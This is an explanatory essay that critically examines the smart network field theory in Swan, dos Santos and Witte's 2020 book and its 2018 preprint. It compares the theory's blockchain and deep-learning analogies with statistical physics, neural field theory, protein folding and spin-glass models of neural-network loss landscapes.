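# Smart network field theory in "Quantum Computing: Physics, Blockchains, and Deep Learning Smart Networks"

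## What is the book, and what problem does it address?

*Quantum Computing: Physics, Blockchains, and Deep Learning Smart Networks* is a book by Melanie Swan, Renato dos Santos and Frank Witte, published by World Scientific in 2020. It is about what Swan calls smart networks, which are large networks whose software acts mostly on its own, such as blockchains, deep learning systems and fleets of drones. The authors hold that these networks have grown too large and complex for existing research methods. They turn to physics because physicists have long experience with systems of enormous numbers of interacting parts. Smart network field theory is their attempt to describe, monitor and control smart networks with methods from physics. They also propose a quantum version, which draws on research on quantum gravity.

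### The authors and their texts

Swan came to the subject from finance and philosophy. She wrote *Blockchain: Blueprint for a New Economy*, founded the Institute for Blockchain Studies, and at the time of the book worked at University College London's Centre for Blockchain Technologies and in Purdue University's philosophy department. Dos Santos, of the Lutheran University of Brazil, has a doctorate in physics and has published on quantum field theory, physics teaching and the philosophy of cryptocurrencies. He has also built software for qualitative physics, a branch of artificial intelligence that reasons about physical systems without numerical equations. Witte earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Heidelberg in 1995 and wrote on phase transitions in field theories before moving to the economics department at University College London. That early work is very close to the physics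 the theory borrows.

Swan gave a talk on smart networks in 2017, before the book, and added the physics with dos Santos in *Smart Network Field Theory* (2018), a preprint posted on 1 October 2018. Witte was not an author of the preprint, but its reference list includes *Blockchain Economics*, a volume he edited with Swan. He joined them for the 2020 book, which nLab (2021), a wiki for mathematics and physics, lists as the second volume of the series "Between Science and Economics". Because the book came two years later and has a third author, a statement in the preprint does not necessarily reflect the book's position.

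The book has fifteen chapters, most of them on the technologies rather than the theory.

| Chapters | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction |
| 2–4 | Smart networks and their field theories; quantum computing, from basic concepts to interference and entanglement |
| 5–8 | Blockchains, classical and quantum; zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement without revealing anything else; cryptography that can withstand quantum computers |
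| 9–10 | Machine learning, classical and quantum |
| 11–12 | Smart network field theory: its models, then its specification and examples |
| 13–14 | The AdS/CFT correspondence; holographic quantum error-correcting codes |
| 15 | "AdS/Smart Network Correspondence" and conclusion |

Chapters 11 and 12 present the theory. The models in chapter 11 come from the statistics of neurons and from spin glasses, which are disordered magnets whose conflicting interactions give them very many low-energy states. Chapters 13 to 15 cover the quantum version.

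### What counts as a smart network

In the 2018 preprint, Swan and dos Santos define smart networks as "intelligent autonomously-operating networks" and regard them as a new kind of global computing infrastructure. Their examples include high-frequency trading, energy grids and drones that strike without a pilot. The 2020 book adds self-driving fleets, automated supply chains, instant auctions for advertising space on web pages, and a future quantum internet. The internet began as a means of communication, but in the authors' view it is becoming a computing platform, because the network now runs code that executes itself.

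Blockchains and deep learning systems are the two main cases, and they work quite differently.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central administrator. The computers gather new transactions into a block and attach a short fingerprint, which a mathematical function computes from the contents of the previous block. Anyone who alters an old entry changes the fingerprint of its block, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, revealing the tampering. The computers also need a rule for who adds the next block. In Bitcoin, they compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error, and the software adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes. Some blockchains also store small programs, called smart contracts, which move money or change records when certain conditions hold, without needing a person's approval.

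A deep learning network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network can label images or continue a text, though no programmer has written rules for either task.

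Swan and dos Santos argue that people who design and operate networks like these need a theory of the network as a whole, because the networks have "thousands, millions, and billions of constituent elements", too many to manage one by one.

This is a sensible starting point, but the comparison with physics is looser than it sounds. Nobody can measure the speed of every molecule in a gas, whereas the operator of a neural network can read every weight exactly, and anyone who runs a full Bitcoin node has the complete ledger. Ordinary training also adjusts each weight separately and automatically, however many there are. Operators usually lack a small set of quantities they could use to predict how the whole system is about to behave. Statistical physics supplies such quantities for gases and magnets, so it is a plausible place to look.

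The parts also differ in kind from one smart network to another. A blockchain runs on computers whose owners may cheat if they can profit from it, whereas a neural network's weights have no such owners. For one theory to cover both, these differences must somehow not matter, and there is a precedent for this in physics.

### What physicists do with very many parts

A microscopic description of a litre of air would give the position and velocity of each of its more than 10²² molecules. A macroscopic description gives its temperature, pressure and volume, which is enough for nearly every practical purpose. Temperature, for example, summarises the motion of all the molecules in a single number. Statistical physics connects the two levels. It assigns every possible arrangement of a system's parts an energy E and a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's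 constant, and uses these to calculate the averages that an instrument would measure.

Sometimes a small change in such a number transforms the whole system. Water freezes at 0 °C. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. Its atoms act as tiny magnets, which tend to line up below that temperature and are scrambled by heat above it. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition, and criticality is the state of a system at or near one. Close to iron's transition, a disturbance in one spot can affect atoms very far away. Here, too, the fine detail of the parts matters little. Certain magnets and ordinary fluids follow the same mathematical laws near their critical points, although their atoms have little in common. A common theory of blockchains and neural networks would need this precedent.

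Criticality appeals to people who run automated networks because they would like a warning before a sudden disruption. On 6 May 2010, for example, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while trading programs rapidly passed contracts among themselves. This may not have been a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because a system can change abruptly for many reasons, including a single large order.

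Smart network field theory is part of what Swan and dos Santos call technophysics, the application of physics to the study of technology. The word follows the pattern of biophysics and econophysics.

### What "field" means here

In physics, a field is a quantity that has a value at every point in space, such as the temperature in a room or the strength of a magnet's pull. A field theory adds a rule for how the values at different points depend on each other. For a block of iron, a physicist can replace the individual atoms with the average magnetisation around each point, write down the energy of every possible pattern of magnetisation, and calculate how strongly the values at two distant points vary together. Physicists can then check the results by experiment.

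Swan and dos Santos use the word "field" more freely. In some places they call a system a field because an operator can control its many units as one, as a commander might direct a swarm of drones with a single instruction. In others they mean that one can calculate a value at every point in the network. The second sense is fairly close to ordinary usage, provided that "points" means computers or artificial neurons and not places in space. The first describes an engineering goal. Such control doesn't require a field theory, and many systems that have good field theories, such as the weather, can't be controlled this way.

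The two authors acknowledge that their theory treats systems qualitatively, not algorithmically, and that "field" is mostly an analogy, so it would be unfair to fault the 2018 preprint for lacking the derivations of a physics paper. But they also want the theory to monitor and control networks. Monitoring requires a number to watch and a threshold for raising an alarm. An analogy can suggest which number to try, but somebody then has to define it for a particular network and test whether it gives any warning.

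### The quantum version

The 2020 book says it derives its theories from two bodies of physics, statistical field theories of neurons and the AdS/CFT correspondence. The correspondence, which Juan Maldacena proposed in 1997, is a conjecture that has passed many tests. It equates two theories that look very different. One describes gravity inside anti-de Sitter space (AdS), a negatively curved space whose boundary is infinitely far from any interior point. The other is a conformal field theory (CFT), which is defined on that boundary and has no gravity and no built-in length scale. A dictionary translates between them. In the best-known case, where the boundary has four dimensions, one entry is Δ(Δ − 4) = m²R², where m is the mass of a particle in the interior, R is the radius of curvature, and Δ determines how quickly correlations of the matching boundary quantity fade with distance. For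 a massless particle, Δ = 4, so the correlations fall as the inverse eighth power of the distance. Physicists value the dictionary because a problem that is intractable in one theory is often manageable in the other. The holographic codes of chapter 14 come from the same research. They store information about the interior redundantly on the boundary, so that it survives the loss of part of the boundary.

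Most systems with many parts have no such counterpart. In *Holography from Conformal Field Theory*, Heemskerk, Penedones and colleagues (2009) asked which conformal field theories describe an interior where physics is local, meaning that objects interact only when they meet. They conjectured that two conditions suffice. The first is a large-N expansion, in which correlated fluctuations of the theory's basic quantities shrink relative to uncorrelated ones as a parameter N grows, which makes gravity weak in the interior. The second is a large gap, which means that every basic quantity with spin above two has a very large Δ, so the matching particles are too heavy to have much effect. They confirmed the conjecture for a broad range of theories, to the first nontrivial order in 1/N². They also point out that the well-known vector models have the large-N expansion without the gap, and they expect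 string effects at full strength in the interiors of these models, so a large N is not enough on its own, even in a conformal theory.

Before any of this applied to a blockchain, someone would need to write down its variables and a probability law for them, and then show that the resulting correlations have conformal symmetry. Physical systems typically have that symmetry only at a critical point. Bitcoin looks like a poor candidate, since its ten-minute block interval is the sort of built-in scale that the symmetry rules out. The next steps would be to show that the network has the large-N expansion and the gap, and then to calculate some property of it and get the same answer on both sides of the dictionary.

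Research on neural networks has gone further, in a programme called neural network field theory. A network with randomly drawn weights computes a random function, so drawing the weights at random defines a probability distribution over functions. A field theory is also such a distribution. In *Conformal Fields from Neural Networks*, Halverson, Naskar and Tian (2024) constructed conformal fields by taking networks with suitable symmetries in a space with two extra dimensions and restricting the inputs to a cone within it. In *Neural Network Field Theory and the AdS/CFT Correspondence*, Ageev, Ageeva and Bernakevich (2026) then modelled a field in the interior, anti-de Sitter space. They built neurons from cosines and Bessel functions, the natural wave patterns of that space, so that the correlations of the network's output match those of a known field there. With a cutoff on the highest frequencies,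 the two-point correlations match exactly even for a finite number of neurons. When they moved the inputs towards the boundary, they recovered the correlations predicted by the AdS/CFT dictionary.

However, Ageev and colleagues set the shape of space in advance, and they state that their construction establishes neither dynamical gravity nor a complete duality. They also found that different network designs can produce the same leading boundary correlations but describe different interiors, which makes it harder to infer a network's hidden organisation from its visible behaviour. Physicists built these networks to reproduce a field theory they already had. A deep learning system in use has one set of weights, which training has fitted to data. To apply the correspondence to such a system, someone would have to show that its statistics take the required form without being designed to.

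## How is the theory built?

In their 2018 preprint, *Smart Network Field Theory*, Swan and dos Santos build the basic theory with effective field theories, a more general tool than the AdS/CFT correspondence. An effective field theory describes a system at one scale and leaves out detail that hardly matters there. Newtonian gravity is also an effective theory, because it omits the corrections of general relativity but still lets astronomers calculate most planetary orbits very accurately.

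### The four-step recipe

Swan and dos Santos give four steps for constructing such a theory:

1. Describe the whole system: its scope, shape and levels.
2. Identify its parts, how they interact, and its overall quantities.
3. Choose the degrees of freedom, meaning the features that matter for the problem, and decide what finer structure to ignore.
4. Write down the mathematics, for example by averaging over the finer behaviour to get a simpler model with one global term, such as a Hamiltonian.

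Nearly all the difficulty is in steps 3 and 4, as the preprint's example from particle physics shows. Physicists who study bottom quarks can leave the much heavier W boson out of their equations, but because a bottom quark decays by means of the W boson, they have to replace it with a direct interaction between the lighter particles. They calculate the strength of this interaction, G, from G/√2 = g²/8M², where g is the original coupling and M is the boson's mass. They can also estimate the error, which is about the square of the ratio of the quark's mass to the boson's, (5/80)², or 0.4 per cent.

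Someone modeling a smart network would likewise have to work out how the ignored parts affect the rest and how much error ignoring them causes, but the recipe includes neither step.

### The three elements

Swan and dos Santos say a smart network field theory needs at least three elements. The first is a temperature term, a single number that describes the whole network, as temperature does for a gas. The second is an operator such as a Hamiltonian, which assigns a number to each configuration of the system. The third is portability across scales, so that whoever runs the network can move between its levels and choose the best one for intervening.

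They then fill in a large table with a row for each kind of network. These are the entries for the brain, which serves as a model, and for a blockchain.

| | Brain | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | Neurons | Computers in the network (nodes) |
| Interactions | Signals, cascades of firing | Confirmation, transfer, exchange |
| Temperature term | Signalling strength | Hash rate |
| Hamiltonian term | Firing-rate function | "Blockchain Hamiltonian", for example node capacity |
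| Link between scales | Moment-generating function | Merkle tree |
| Threshold trigger | Spiking function | Algorithmic trust, information liquidity |
| Phase transition | Signalling cascade, directed percolation | 51% attack, denial-of-service attack, fork |
| Control mechanism | Path integral from control theory | Curve smoothness |

The hash rate is the combined number of guesses per second that competing computers make at Bitcoin's puzzle. A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of many transactions in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. In a 51% attack, someone with more than half of the hash rate outpaces everyone else and replaces recent blocks. A denial-of-service attack floods the nodes with traffic, and a fork splits the network into groups that keep different ledgers. Algorithmic trust and information liquidity are harder to define, and the preprint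 has no formula for either.

The two columns look alike, but only the brain column has a derivation behind it.

### Cowan's theory of brain activity

The derivation is the work of Jack Cowan, a mathematical neuroscientist at the University of Chicago, and his collaborators. In the early 1970s he and Hugh Wilson described a patch of cortex with two quantities, the proportions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that are active. Excitatory neurons make others more likely to fire and inhibitory neurons make them less likely. Cowan had noticed a resemblance to ecology, as Bressloff, Ermentrout and colleagues (2016) recount in *Stochastic Network Models in Neuroscience*, and cast the excitatory population as prey and the inhibitory one as predators. Cowan, Neuman and van Drongelen (2016), in *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, write the equations as follows:

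τ dE/dt = −E + (1 − rE) f_E(w_EE E − w_EI I + h_E)

τ dI/dt = −I + (1 − rI) f_I(w_IE E − w_II I + h_I)

E and I are the proportions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that are active, and τ sets how quickly activity dies away without input. After a neuron fires, it cannot fire again for a brief period. The length of that period is r, so 1 − rE is the proportion of excitatory neurons ready to fire. The weight w_EI is how strongly inhibitory neurons act on excitatory ones, and the other weights follow the same pattern. h is the input from outside the patch. The function f gives the proportion of ready neurons that a given total input would set off. It is S-shaped because neurons have different thresholds, most of which are near the middle of the range.

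This is a mean-field theory, a method that physicists first devised for magnets. Chow and Karimipanah (2019) explain in *Before and beyond the Wilson-Cowan equations* that a physicist calculates the average state of one atom's spin from the unknown average of its neighbours, then requires the two averages to be equal. The method works if each unit has many neighbours and the units are nearly uncorrelated, because then the fluctuations cancel out.

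Cowan and colleagues quantify the fluctuations in neural activity. If N neurons fire independently, their total activity has an average proportional to N and a spread proportional to √N, so the relative spread shrinks as the network grows. Near a critical point, the fluctuations no longer cancel out in this way. Let x be a small departure from equilibrium that obeys dx/dt = −λx + noise, where λ is the rate at which the network recovers and Q is the strength of the noise. The variance of x is then Q/(2λ). At the critical point, λ reaches zero and the variance grows without limit, so an expansion that treats fluctuations as small corrections to the average no longer works.

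A network's average activity can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. Cowan and colleagues review simulations of a network with 800 excitatory neurons, in which researchers strengthened excitation and inhibition together. The difference between the two weights stayed at 0.2, while their sum rose from 0.8 to 13.8. The equilibrium stayed the same, but the activity changed from random flickering to random bursts. The burst sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.62, fairly close to the −1.5 that John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz had measured in slices of rat cortex.

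### From spikes to a phase transition

In 2007, Michael Buice and Cowan developed a theory that keeps the fluctuations. *p-Adic statistical field theory of fluctuation effects in hierarchical neural networks* (Zúñiga-Galindo, 2026) restates their derivation before extending it.

Buice and Cowan start with a master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible pattern of activity. Neuron i has n_i active spikes. Each spike fades at a rate α, and the neuron gains new ones at a rate f(Σ_j w_ij n_j + h), where w_ij is the influence of neuron j on neuron i. They then rewrite the equation as a path integral, a sum over all possible histories of the network, each weighted by e^(−S). The action, S, depends on the density of activity φ and on a second field, φ̃, which accounts for fluctuations.

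If one keeps only the history that dominates the sum, the average activity a obeys ∂a/∂t = −αa + f(w⋆a + h), where w⋆a is the weighted activity arriving at each point. This is a simple version of the Wilson–Cowan equations. To go further, Buice and Cowan expand f for a network that is nearly silent. With short-range connections and no outside input, and after some rescaling, the terms that matter over long distances and times are:

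S = ∫ [φ̃(∂_t + μ − D∇²)φ + gφ̃φ(φ − φ̃)]

Here D measures how fast activity spreads, and g measures the strength of the interactions. The term with φ² limits growth, and the term with φ̃² represents the randomness of one spike setting off others. μ is the distance to the critical point. In the simplest approximation, it is zero when each spike triggers, on average, exactly one more before it fades.

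Physicists already knew this action from directed percolation, a process in which activity either passes to neighbours or dies out. Below the threshold the activity always dies out and the network then stays silent, while above it activity can continue indefinitely. In fewer than four dimensions, fluctuations change the exponents near the transition. Buice and Cowan nevertheless expected cortex to show the mean-field exponents, such as the −1.5 for bursts, because each neuron has many connections.

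This theory derives a phase transition from the behaviour of the parts, although Zúñiga-Galindo notes that nobody has yet made it mathematically rigorous. The results depend on how the neurons behave and how they are connected. Swan and dos Santos summarise a version in which neurons can be quiescent, active or refractory (resting), and they assign it to ordinary directed percolation. *Self-consistent formulations for stochastic nonlinear neuronal dynamics* (2018) instead places Buice and Cowan's three-state model in a different class, directed percolation with a conserved quantity. Zúñiga-Galindo simulated neurons in a tree-like hierarchy and found a burst exponent of magnitude 3/2 when connections weakened slowly with distance, but a smaller one when they weakened quickly. So one can't assume that a blockchain would have the same transition as the brain just because both are large networks.

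A theory of blockchains could still use the master equation. As Zúñiga-Galindo points out, the equation applies to any finite set of units with any table of weights, and geometry enters only later. Swan and dos Santos propose two states for a blockchain node, broadcasting and quiescent, which would be enough to begin. But they don't give the rates at which nodes change state, and those rates produce the transition in Cowan's theory. Someone would have to measure, for example, how much more likely a node is to go offline after its neighbours do. Node owners can also restart their machines whenever they like, so the network would have no permanently silent state, and without one the sharp transition of directed percolation disappears.

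### Is hash rate a temperature?

Swan and dos Santos justify the temperature term by claiming that one arises naturally in any system with a conserved quantity. In physics, energy is such a quantity. When two bodies touch, one gains the energy that the other loses, and the exchange continues until moving energy in either direction would no longer increase their total entropy. The bodies then have the same temperature T, where 1/T is the rate at which a body's entropy grows with its energy.

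Hash rate doesn't fit this argument because it isn't conserved. It rises when miners, the owners of the competing computers, switch on more machines, and falls when they switch them off. One miner can gain hash rate without any other part of the network losing it. The error rate, the preprint's temperature term for deep learning, isn't conserved either, since training is meant to reduce it. The preprint also mentions "system state" as something a system might conserve, but a blockchain's state changes with every block.

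Coins are a nearly conserved quantity in Bitcoin. Apart from newly issued coins, whatever one wallet pays out goes to another wallet or a miner. Real balances are much more unequal than the exponential distribution that the usual argument from statistical physics would predict if payments moved coins at random. The average balance would be the temperature in that distribution, but it's hard to see what an operator would learn from it.

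Hash rate need not be a temperature to be a useful summary of the computing power behind Bitcoin. Anyone can estimate it to within about 8 per cent from the difficulty of the puzzle and the timing of a day's 144 or so blocks. But Swan and dos Santos want a measure that warns of a forming 51% attack, and the total hash rate can't do this because the danger depends on how miners share it. Suppose an attacker has a fraction q of the total and starts z blocks behind. If q is less than one half, the probability of ever catching up is (q/(1 − q))^z. From six blocks behind, an attacker with 30 per cent of the hash rate succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time, and one with 45 per cent succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. At one half or more, success is certain. There is a threshold, but the total hash rate could be the same in all three cases.

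### A Hamiltonian without interactions

For a magnet or a spin glass, a standard Hamiltonian is

H = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j − Σ h_i s_i

Each spin s_i is +1 or −1, and the first sum includes each pair of spins once. J_ij is the strength of the interaction between spins i and j, and h_i is the external field on spin i. If J_ij is positive, the energy is lower when the two spins have the same sign.

The interaction term makes a phase transition possible. If every spin in a magnet has z neighbours with the same positive coupling J, then in the mean-field approximation the average spin m satisfies m = tanh((zJm + h)/kT). With no outside field (h = 0), the only solution at high temperature is m = 0. When kT falls below zJ, two more solutions appear, one with most spins up and the other with most spins down, and the magnet settles into one of them. Without the interaction, J is zero and the equation becomes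 m = tanh(h/kT), which changes smoothly at every temperature above absolute zero, so there is no phase transition however many spins the magnet has.

In *Smart Network Field Theory*, Swan and dos Santos suggest a "blockchain Hamiltonian" that adds up the probabilities that individual nodes are available to provide some service, such as credit. The sum, C = Σ p_i, is the network's expected capacity. It contains no interaction between nodes, so nobody can derive a phase transition from it. Making each p_i depend on the state of other nodes would introduce interactions, but the preprint gives no rule for doing so.

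Suppose a network has 10,000 nodes, roughly the size that the preprint reports for Bitcoin in 2018, and each node is available with probability 0.7. The expected capacity is then 7,000 nodes. If nodes fail independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 46, so capacity almost always stays close to 7,000. If instead every node depends on the same hosting provider, which is up 70 per cent of the time, expected capacity is still 7,000, but there is a 70 per cent chance that all 10,000 nodes are available and a 30 per cent chance that none are. The standard deviation is then about 4,583.

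Much weaker dependence would also matter. If every pair of nodes has correlation ρ, the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], so a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 46 to about 460. Expected capacity is useful for planning how much service to offer, but it leaves out the dependence between nodes, which an operator worried about a sudden collapse most needs to know.

### Moving between scales

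Physicists move between scales by averaging over small blocks of a magnet, working out the effective interactions between the blocks, and repeating the process with larger ones. After many rounds, only the large-scale behaviour remains.

Swan and dos Santos offer the Merkle tree as the blockchain's way of spanning scales, since it reduces many transactions to one hash, the Merkle root. This is very useful for checking records, because a computer needs only 11 other hashes to prove that a block of 2,000 transactions includes a particular one. But the root is not an average, as temperature is. Changing one payment by the smallest possible amount changes the root completely, whereas speeding up one molecule barely changes the temperature of a room. No one can work out the volume of trade or the health of the network from the root, either.

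The preprint's other example comes from options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Swan and dos Santos describe price, delta, gamma and vega as four levels, each the rate of change of the one before. They write that many traders work at vega because the curve is smoothest there, and they propose finding a network's smoothest level in the same way, by taking derivatives of its Hamiltonian.

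However, this isn't what vega means. If V is the option's price, A the price of the asset and σ the asset's volatility, the standard definitions are:

- delta = ∂V/∂A
- gamma = ∂²V/∂A²
- vega = ∂V/∂σ

Vega is the option's sensitivity to volatility. The rate at which gamma changes with the asset price is a separate quantity, which traders call speed. In the standard Black–Scholes model of a simple option on a share without dividends, vega equals A²σT times gamma, where T is the time to expiry, so vega is not a further derivative with respect to the asset price.

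The mistake affects the method as well as the example, because taking derivatives usually makes a curve rougher. A ripple of 0.01 sin(100x) is barely visible on a graph, but its first derivative has a height of 1 and its second a height of 100. Averaging or integrating has the opposite effect. The preprint mentions integrals in passing, but it concretely proposes taking partial derivatives. The blockchain's control mechanism in the table, "curve smoothness", relies on this step.

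### The limits that the authors admit

Swan and dos Santos anticipate many of these objections. They concede that critics could accuse them of overreaching and that they haven't included the underlying equations. They also haven't tested the theory on data, and don't know whether suitable data would be available. Smart networks may be too unlike one another for a common theory to be useful. Even a working theory might not predict a phase transition early enough for anyone to act, and they leave open what the action would be.

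They reply that people are adopting these technologies so quickly that it isn't too early to start on a theory, and that the effort is "at minimum, not futile". The history of Cowan's field gives them some support. Raymond Beurle published the first field theory of neural activity in 1956. Chow and Karimipanah describe how he left out inhibitory neurons and wrongly concluded that steady random activity was impossible. Cowan and colleagues explain that he also counted only the neurons that received exactly the threshold input, when he should have counted all those that received at least that much. Others corrected these errors in work that led to the Wilson–Cowan equations. They could do so because Beurle had written an equation for how active neurons activate others, but the preprint has no such equation for the nodes of a blockchain.

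## What does the theory say about deep learning, and is it right?

Deep learning ought to suit the theory better than blockchains do, because it already has an equation, the loss function, which training minimises. This function assigns a number to every setting of a network's weights according to how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A physicist can treat that number as an energy and study the landscape of high and low values. Swan and dos Santos adopt this idea in *Smart Network Field Theory*, but their separate analysis of deep learning doesn't match it.

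| | Spin glass version | Separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | Artificial neurons | Perceptrons |
| Interactions | Loss minimisation | Signals forward, corrections backward |
| Temperature term | Convergence, errors | Error rate |
| Hamiltonian term | Hamiltonian | Activation function, regularisation |
| Link between scales | Glass transition | Long short-term memory |
| Phase transition | Convergence | Endless loop, no stopping |

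"Quantum Computing: Physics, Blockchains, and Deep Learning Smart Networks" calls an artificial neuron a perceptron. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and long short-term memory is a network design that learns which parts of a sequence to remember.

The phase transition in the left column is a success, since convergence means that training has settled on a solution. In the right column it is a failure, but an unlikely one, because an ordinary network runs through its layers once and stops. Training can fail suddenly in another way. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size. If c is 10, a step size of 0.19 shrinks the distance by 10 per cent each time, while a step size of 0.21 increases it by 10 per cent, so the weights diverge. An operator can calculate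 this threshold, ηc = 2, and watch for it.

### Softmax has a temperature, but it isn't the error rate

Softmax is the function that most classifiers and language models use in their last step. It turns a list of scores z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Softmax is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with −z_i as the energy of option i and T as the temperature. This is probably the most exact link between physics and everyday deep learning, but Swan and dos Santos misdescribe it. They call softmax a Hamiltonian-type operator that measures the errors of nodes. But a Hamiltonian supplies the energies that softmax converts into probabilities, and it is the loss function that measures errors. They also call softmax a renormalisation function, but dividing numbers by their sum is only normalisation. In physics, renormalisation is a method of moving between scales.

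Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent at temperature T = 1, and 51, 31 and 19 per cent at T = 2. The order never changes, so a classifier that picks the most likely label has the same error rate at every temperature.

A further difficulty is that the spin glass version treats the loss as the energy, so error has to serve as both energy and temperature. In a system at equilibrium, average energy rises with temperature, so either could be inferred from the other. But a network in training isn't at equilibrium, and its error also depends on its size and its data. The error rate is still worth monitoring during training.

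### How a protein finds its shape

The spin glass version draws on the work of Peter Wolynes, a theoretical chemist who studies how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape to work. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, 1995), which Wolynes co-wrote, starts from Cyrus Levinthal's puzzle about how proteins find that shape. If each of 100 amino acids can take only two positions, the chain has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible shapes. Trying them all at a rate of one per picosecond would take more than ten billion years, yet proteins fold quickly.

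Levinthal's estimate assumes that the chain is equally likely to try any shape, but real chains favour shapes with lower energy. If energy tends to fall as the shape gets closer to the correct one, the energy landscape is a funnel, and the chain can reach the correct shape after trying only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

The funnel isn't smooth, because some wrong contacts between amino acids also lower the energy. Bryngelson and colleagues describe the bumps with the random energy model, which draws the energy of each wrong shape independently from a bell curve of width ΔE. At temperature T, the number of shapes that the chain visits is about

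exp[S/k − ΔE²/(2k²T²)]

where S is the entropy of all the shapes available. As the chain cools, this number shrinks, and it reaches one at the glass temperature, T_g = ΔE/√(2kS). The chain is then stuck in one of a few low-energy shapes, which may look nothing like the right one. Motion slows down well before that point. The typical time to escape from a wrong shape grows as exp[(ΔE/kT)²], so cooling the chain from kT = ΔE/2 to kT = ΔE/4 makes each escape about 160,000 times slower.

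A chain therefore folds well if the funnel is steep enough for it to fold before the bumps trap it. The folding temperature, T_f, is the temperature at which the folded and unfolded states are equally likely. Sequences that fold well have a high ratio of T_f to T_g, and Bryngelson and colleagues suggest that evolution has selected for them. They call this the principle of minimal frustration, because natural proteins have unusually few conflicts between contacts.

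They illustrate the idea with simulations by Nicholas Socci and José Onuchic of chains with 27 units on a cubic grid. The units were of two types, and neighbours of the same type attracted each other more strongly. The glass temperature (T_g) was close to 1 for all six sequences, but the folding temperature (T_f) ranged from 0.83 to about 1.29. The three sequences with T_f above T_g needed 16 to 23 million steps to fold at their best temperature, while the other three needed 52 to 97 million.

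### Does a glass transition produce the solution?

In their main text, Swan and dos Santos write that a system overcomes a flat, glassy landscape "by producing a glass transition", which creates a funnel and leads to a solution. In an appendix, they write that good design might avoid the glass transition entirely. Bryngelson and colleagues support only the appendix, because in their theory the folding transition produces the solution and the glass transition hinders it. They write that some proteins can still fold after passing through a glass transition, but such a protein folds slowly along a few paths, and a single mutation can greatly change its speed.

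The error probably comes from confusing "flat" with "glassy". The landscape in Levinthal's paradox is flat, while a glassy landscape is rough, with many deep valleys. The theory also describes the funnel as both rugged and convex, which is impossible because a convex surface has no separate valleys.

The theory also gets the spin glass backwards, presenting it as an improvement on the random energy model because it guides a system to its solution. Bryngelson and colleagues treat the spin glass as the standard example of a system with too many conflicts to settle into one best arrangement, and the random energy model they use comes from spin glass theory. On their account, proteins fold reliably because evolution has made them less like spin glasses.

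### Training as a spin glass

Swan and dos Santos cite a serious theory that connects spin glasses to deep learning. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) sought to explain why large networks reach similar accuracy from different random starting points, even though their loss functions have many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve.

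They considered a network with H layers of weights and a single output. Its units use the ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the H weights along it, or zero if any ReLU on the path outputs zero.

To turn this sum into a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues had to simplify it a great deal. They assumed that every path carries its own independent random input, though in a real network all the paths from one pixel carry the same value. For a network with 100 inputs and 25 hidden units, this replaces 100 pixel values with 2,500 independent ones. They also assumed that each path is on with the same probability, whatever the input, and that the network has relatively few distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections. Finally, they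 fixed the sum of the squared weights. For three layers, the loss becomes

L = (1/Λ) Σ X_ijk w_i w_j w_k, with Σ w_i² = Λ

apart from constants. The X's are independent random numbers, and Λ is the cube root of the number of paths.

This is the Hamiltonian of the spherical p-spin model with p = 3. Barrat (1997), in *The p-spin spherical spin glass model*, defines p as the number of spins multiplied together in each term. Swan and dos Santos cite Barrat's review, but they explain the name by saying that the spins are the coordinates of "a point P". They also say that the spins sum to one, but the model requires their squares to sum to the number of spins. The mistake about p matters because p equals the number of layers, which is how a network's depth enters the theory. The spins correspond to weights, but the particles in the preprint's table are neurons, so the table doesn't describe the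 model it is supposed to summarise.

Mathematicians had already worked out where the minima of this model lie. When Λ is large, nearly all local minima fall in a narrow band just above the lowest possible loss. The top of the band is at −2Λ√((H − 1)/H). For three layers (H = 3) this is about −1.633Λ, and the lowest possible loss is about −1.657Λ, so a minimum at the top of the band is within 1.5 per cent of the lowest. Critical points, where the surface is level, almost always have many downhill directions if they lie well above the band, so gradient descent can leave them.

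Choromanska and colleagues expected training to get stuck near the top of the band. Barrat describes the same behaviour in a spin glass suddenly cooled from a random state. Its energy approaches the threshold from above and never reaches the lower states that would dominate at equilibrium. Going deeper means crossing barriers that grow with Λ, which takes exponentially long. But training doesn't have to find the lowest minimum, and a network that reaches it may do worse on new data. Swan and dos Santos treat protein folding and network training as descents through a funnel. This misses the main point of the spin glass result, which is that a network can stop at any of a huge number of good solutions, while a protein has to reach one particular shape.

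The experiments show that large networks train reliably, but not that deeper networks have the predicted band. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, to recognise small images of handwritten digits. As the networks grew, their final losses became more alike and bad results became rarer. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 to 0.41, which supports the view that searching for the lowest training loss isn't worthwhile. However, these networks had one hidden layer, so H was 2 and the matching spin glass multiplies weights in pairs. On a sphere, such a function has only two local minima, which are mirror images with the same value, so the band has no width.

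### What later researchers made of it

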